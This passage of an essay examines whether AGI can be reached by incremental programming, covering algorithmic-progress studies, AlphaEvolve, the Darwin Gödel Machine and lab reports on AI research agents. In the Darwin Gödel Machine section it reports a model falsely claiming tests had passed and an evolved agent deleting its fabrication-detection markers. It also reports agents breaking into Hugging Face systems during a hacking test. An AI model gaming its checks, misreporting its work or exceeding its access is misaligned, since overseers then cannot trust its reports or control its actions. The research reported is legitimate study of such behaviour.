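This counts against projects like Cyc and supports the hope of doing without a theory of how people think. Brooks objected within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity was still needed and had only moved to a different part of the work. Networks that recognise images, for example, work well partly because people built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture. Learning this from scratch would have taken far more training. Roitblat's list of human choices supports Brooks, and so does the history of the transformer, since its designers had to find a structure that could use the available chips.

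Language models also contain human knowledge from the text they are trained on. For this reason, Sutton doubted in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they were a clear case of his lesson. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models have come closer than Hanson thought possible to getting intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, but their data is not very raw, because billions of people had already described the world in words. GPT-3 was trained on about two thousand times as many words as a child hears by about age twelve.

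### How large the steps were

For the effort view to be right, the steps must be small enough to find by trial and error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on whether language models improved through such steps. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which improvements were responsible.

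Researchers took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from an older recurrent network called an LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The total reduction was still below a factor of 100 after adding other researchers' estimates for changes the experiments had not tested.

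The explanation they propose is that some improvements are worth more on a larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and compared the curves. A thousandfold increase in computation cut the removable part of the loss by 37 per cent for the LSTM and by 47 per cent for the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the budget. It was a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the curves imply a total gain of 3,360:

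| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72 per cent |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16 per cent |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12 per cent |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress, a share calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was less steady than a smooth trend suggests, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

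The exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written about an earlier version of the results, pointed out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions concerned budgets about a million times larger. If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range. The two changes account for most of the gain in either case. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM, which few people have tried to train on a large scale.

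Data is another possible source of progress, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of one year's published model designs with one year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better designs a factor of 3.7. The data improved because people collected more of the web and learned to filter it, for instance by training one program to predict which pages would help another. This work seems like incremental engineering, though the comparison starts with GPT-2 and so leaves out the switch to transformers. Patel and Han also warn that filtering may matter less for large models, and that design changes may have mattered mainly by making large training runs possible.

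In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) attribute the gains in efficiency largely to "many incremental changes that stack up" rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) cite Katja Grace's 2013 study of older fields of computing, including chess, Go and physics simulation, where better methods also mostly brought small gains and progress was fairly smooth over the years.

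*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the gains depended on scale but suggests another reason. Companies were buying more computing power every year, so researchers looked for methods that would use it. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have found different improvements that helped small models more. The paper also gives a simple extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the training computation. Once A is larger than T, a better method adds nothing without more computation.

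The transformer's enormous effect in Gundlach's result does not show that it was hard to find. In terms of the 1,000-bit search, it may have been a step of modest size. Attention and most of the transformer's other parts were already in use, and a team of eight could test a version in twelve hours. Nobody can measure how many bits the step took, but other groups were also trying to get rid of recurrence at the time, which suggests that the idea was within reach.

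The finding does raise a difficulty for trial and error, because trials are usually small. A method that works well only at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it should replace. Extending the fitted curves downwards, which is as risky as extending them upwards, suggests that the LSTM and the transformer perform equally well at around 10^13 operations. A fast workstation in the mid-1990s could perhaps have done that many in a day. A researcher who had thought of the transformer then might reasonably have abandoned it.

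### Sudden abilities or sudden scores

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no simple arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then their scores jumped.

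Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, a steady improvement on single digits looks like this on a ten-digit answer:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
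|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) found that language models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size when answers were given partial credit. In a large collection of language tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. A harsh enough measure could even make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks.

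Some jumps are still real. A program that is 90 per cent correct may not run, so the all-or-nothing score matters most to its user. The induction heads also formed abruptly inside the network, whichever test the researchers used. But the smooth measure matters more for the question of search. A team that judged models only by whether they could add would have seen years of zeros and might have given up. The loss kept improving during that time, so the models' developers had a reason to continue.

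### How general the systems are in late 2026

Since GPT-3, companies have added a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Patel and Han think that much of the progress of the last two years came from this stage. It is more deliberate than training a model to predict web text, because people have to build the practice problems and their tests. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such practice environments. This partly returns to Hanson's picture, in which people supply content skill by skill.

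Some of the results are impressive. Genewein and colleagues list a machine-made proof about the equations of fluid flow and work on new uses for existing drugs. Roitblat argued in 2025 that models could report other people's insights but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. New mathematical proofs make that claim hard to maintain, at least where a computer can check the proof.

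ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

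The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models, while the higher one shows what the model can do with help from software that suits it. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Roitblat gives a reason for such caution, which is that a passing score doesn't show whether a system used a general method or one that works only for that test.

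Many experts doubted that this approach would lead to AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. They answered before most of the results above, and the question did not cover new training methods. In September 2026, Marcus still disputed that Astra was AGI, and the French magazine Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Even Genewein and colleagues, who expect rapid progress, treat AGI as still to come, perhaps within a decade.

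Current systems can clearly do tasks that nobody built them for. Researchers disagree about whether they can do most of the intellectual work people do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were willing to call much weaker models AGI because of their breadth, whereas LeCun and Marcus give more weight to the abilities that models lack. A few years of seeing which jobs the systems can take over from start to finish might settle the disagreement, but another test score is unlikely to.

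### What each view gains and loses

Language models support the effort view most strongly on the question of theory. Contrary to what McCarthy expected, GPT-2 answered questions by methods that its designers could not have written down. Language models also depended on unplanned work by outsiders who were not trying to build AGI. Chip makers developed graphics processors for video games, and millions of people put text and code on the web for their own reasons. Lehman and Stanley's robots similarly reached their goal by way of places that nobody had marked as progress.

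But the version of the view that relies on programmer-years is poorly supported. The transformer paper has eight authors and the GPT-2 paper has six. Thousands more programmers adding features to narrow programs would not have produced the 2.8 trillion digits in GPT-3. The people who succeeded wrote programs that learn instead of writing abilities by hand, as Turing recommended when he proposed the child machine.

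Defenders of the understanding view can reply that the missing insight was to write programs that learn. Training a network with many layers requires backpropagation, the method of working out how each parameter contributed to the error, and Roitblat counts its discovery as an insight that no step-by-step procedure would have supplied. The transformer might be another such insight. But these are ideas about how to train networks efficiently, whereas critics such as Deutsch had said that programmers would need to know how minds create explanations. Critics can still make that stronger claim only about the abilities that present systems lack.

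The history of computing power strongly supports the untested view. If the machines of the 1990s were too slow to show the right method's advantage, that decade's failures are weak evidence against the method. The same argument would not excuse the method if progress towards AGI stalled from here. Since GPT-3, developers have trained models with far more computation than Carlsmith estimates a human brain performs by adulthood, and they have had enough money to try many ideas at full scale.

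## AI agents as the large programming workforce

The reply that nobody ran the experiment was easier to defend when every programmer was a person who needed a salary. Companies now also use coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs over many steps with little human help. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

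If those agents worked day and night, they would put in 720,000 hours a day, or 360 programmer-years if a programmer works 250 eight-hour days a year. They would match the 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc in less than six days, the 4,000 programmer-years of Turing's estimate in about eleven days, and the million person-years that Brooks attributed to all AI research in less than eight years. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, since the agent may spend it waiting for an experiment or repeating work without making progress, and thousands of copies of the same few models will tend to make the same mistakes. But a shortage of programmers is no longer a good reason to say that a large trial can't take place.

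### Evolution with a well-read mutator

Some systems do unplanned, incremental programming in almost its pure form, by changing a program, testing it and keeping what works. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe one that they built at Google DeepMind. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores.
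2. The system picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually by rewriting particular lines.
4. A computer runs the new version and scores it, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail quickly.
5. The database stores the promising versions, and the system goes back to step 2.

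*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection. The language model supplies the mutations, and the evaluation function determines which are fit. These mutations are much better than random ones because the model has learned from human programs. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, whereas an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models used millions.

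AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for such methods and improved it, in a process that took 15 mutations, until it found a method with 48. A computer can apply the method to blocks within a larger matrix, so the saving grows. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the number of multiplications falls from about 282 million to 255 million. (People already knew of methods that take fewer than 49, but those don't work on blocks.)

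Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent, sometimes by very little. In 11 dimensions, for example, mathematicians knew how to make 592 equal spheres touch a central one, and AlphaEvolve found a way to fit 593. At Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used in training the Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

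To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team removed them one at a time. Results on the matrix problem got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier gains, and also when a single small model made all the proposals. The first result supports the case for cumulative search. The second counts against the view that effort is enough, because many attempts by a weaker model did not make up for its lower ability.

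The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. But someone has to write the evaluation function before any of these systems can start, and Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that needs experiments by hand. Even in mathematics, the function can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

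### An agent that edits itself

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves its own program, as Eurisko had improved its own rules. The agent is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

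The first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model stayed fixed, but the agent could change the code around it, including the tools. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those that scored well and had produced few new versions. That agent read the records of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system tested the new version on a set of programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

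After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench faults, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes were the sort that a good engineer might try, such as replacing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Some of the gains carried over to other models and to Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages:

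| Tasks | How the agent was evolved or tested | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Evolved and tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Same agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Same agent, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
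| Polyglot | Agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The transfer is evidence that the agent had become better at programming and had not just learned the quirks of one test. But the transfer was uneven, and all of the tasks involved programming.

Two comparisons are more relevant to the effort view. The system did worse when it kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, because one bad change made all later ones harder. Scores had dropped twice along the best agent's lineage, so a search that always built on the highest-scoring agent would have missed it, much as the robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes got stuck near the goal. The system also did worse when the first agent made all the changes, and its gains soon tapered off. Agents that had improved at programming were apparently better at finding the next improvement.

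Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have produced further gains. Their best agent still performed worse than the best commercial ones, and it could not retrain the model it depended on or change the rules for choosing parent agents. Each run was also expensive.

In another experiment, the agent cheated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a test and that the test had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve an agent that didn't do this. The agent's code was supposed to record special markers whenever it really used a tool, and the scoring program counted markers in the model's own text as fabrication. One lineage reduced the fabrication honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two changes by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The fabrication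 continued, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

Stronger agents have done much worse things for a score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

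Researchers have since tried to remove some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a whole branch of the family tree is, which could keep it from overlooking agents that score badly themselves but have excellent descendants. Another limit is that an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing itself, but there is no reason to expect this of one that gets better at, say, marking essays. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by combining the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes in one program, called a hyperagent, which can edit both. This resembles Lenat's heuristics about heuristics. The new systems have a far more knowledgeable source of changes than he had, but they still need a score for each task.

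### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about agents doing AI research comes from the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that such evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases and is not good enough for forecasting.

Anthropic's September 2026 figures rate AI's role in its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

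This is a very fast change, if the ratings are right. Anthropic's own models produced them from internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures who did the work, not its value, so an agent could lead a project that taught nobody anything. Outsiders may eventually be able to check such claims. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

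OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. In May they were still working less than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing on agents each day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Agents had become so good at fixing problems with the company's research software that one team stopped holding its help sessions.

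OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. Each researcher was running more experiments than ever before, but researchers also had much more computing power, so the agents don't account for the whole increase. OpenAI warns that research will probably speed up less than one would expect from these numbers.

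### More code than progress

The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress because agents make code easy to produce. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a blog post that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, since much of that code would have very little value.

A study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, supports the same conclusion. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity. The downloads are weaker evidence, because people may not want more software however good it is. But the gap between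 activity and releases suggests that something other than writing code was holding programmers back.

At Anthropic the obstacle was human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people couldn't check code as fast as Claude produced it, and that the company recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

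1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project. Making it ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.56, and even instant code would give no more than 1.67. To do better, agents have to take over the checking, the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results as well.

Agents are better at reproducing published research than at doing original research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the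 original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may also do better. Still, the pattern fits what agents have achieved elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is an enormous amount of programming, but the AI could refer to the old version to see what the new one should do. The volunteers who built Linux had a similar advantage because they were copying Unix. New research has no old version to compare with, and the agents in Kirgis's study had to judge for themselves which results were worth having.

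### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

A workforce that improves its own tools might need much less effort than Turing's estimate suggests. Suppose that each 1 per cent gain in the speed of research leads to a further gain of r per cent. If r is below 1, an initial gain of 1 per cent grows to a total of about 1/(1 − r) per cent, which is 2 per cent when r is 0.5 and 10 per cent when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the gains continue until some other resource runs out.

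Nobody has measured r for a whole laboratory. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows some feedback, but only inside a small system over two weeks. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which is a case of a model helping to train its successors. Halving the training time would take about seventy such cuts, each on top of the last, and later savings tend to be harder to find.

AI agents may run out of computing power before they run out of ideas, because they can't make more chips by writing code. Genewein and colleagues think that AI research by AI could in principle lead to accelerating growth. They add that such growth in nature usually meets some obstacle early, and that nobody knows where the obstacles are in this case.

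Research can also speed up a great deal without being fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. The review also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of the kind the report used, so asking researchers how much faster they work won't settle the value of r.

### Why this is only a partial trial

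The agents learned to program from human work. Their training data describes backpropagation, evolutionary search and the transformer, so they don't have to discover them. If they produced an AGI tomorrow, a defender of the understanding view could say that the agents had only done the labour of applying people's insights. A cleaner experiment would train a model only on text written before 2017, ask it for a better translation program and see whether it came up with something like the transformer. That would at least show whether agents can make an advance of that size when it isn't in their training data.

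People also decide what the agents work on. They write AlphaEvolve's evaluation functions and choose the research that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carry out. Much of that research aims to improve language models, and companies already have good reason to think these models will become more capable. This search is far narrower than the one described in the original claim, and its success may depend little on the number of programmers.

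The remaining difficulty is that the agents are already fairly general. This alone doesn't disqualify them, because the human programmers in the original claim were also general intelligences who had learned from other people. But the claim was about how programmers would produce the first general machine, and agents built on language models can only show how much further such a machine can get by programming. That is still a useful test of the last steps to AGI for people who think present systems fall well short of it, but it comes too late to test the claim if AGI has already arrived, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think.
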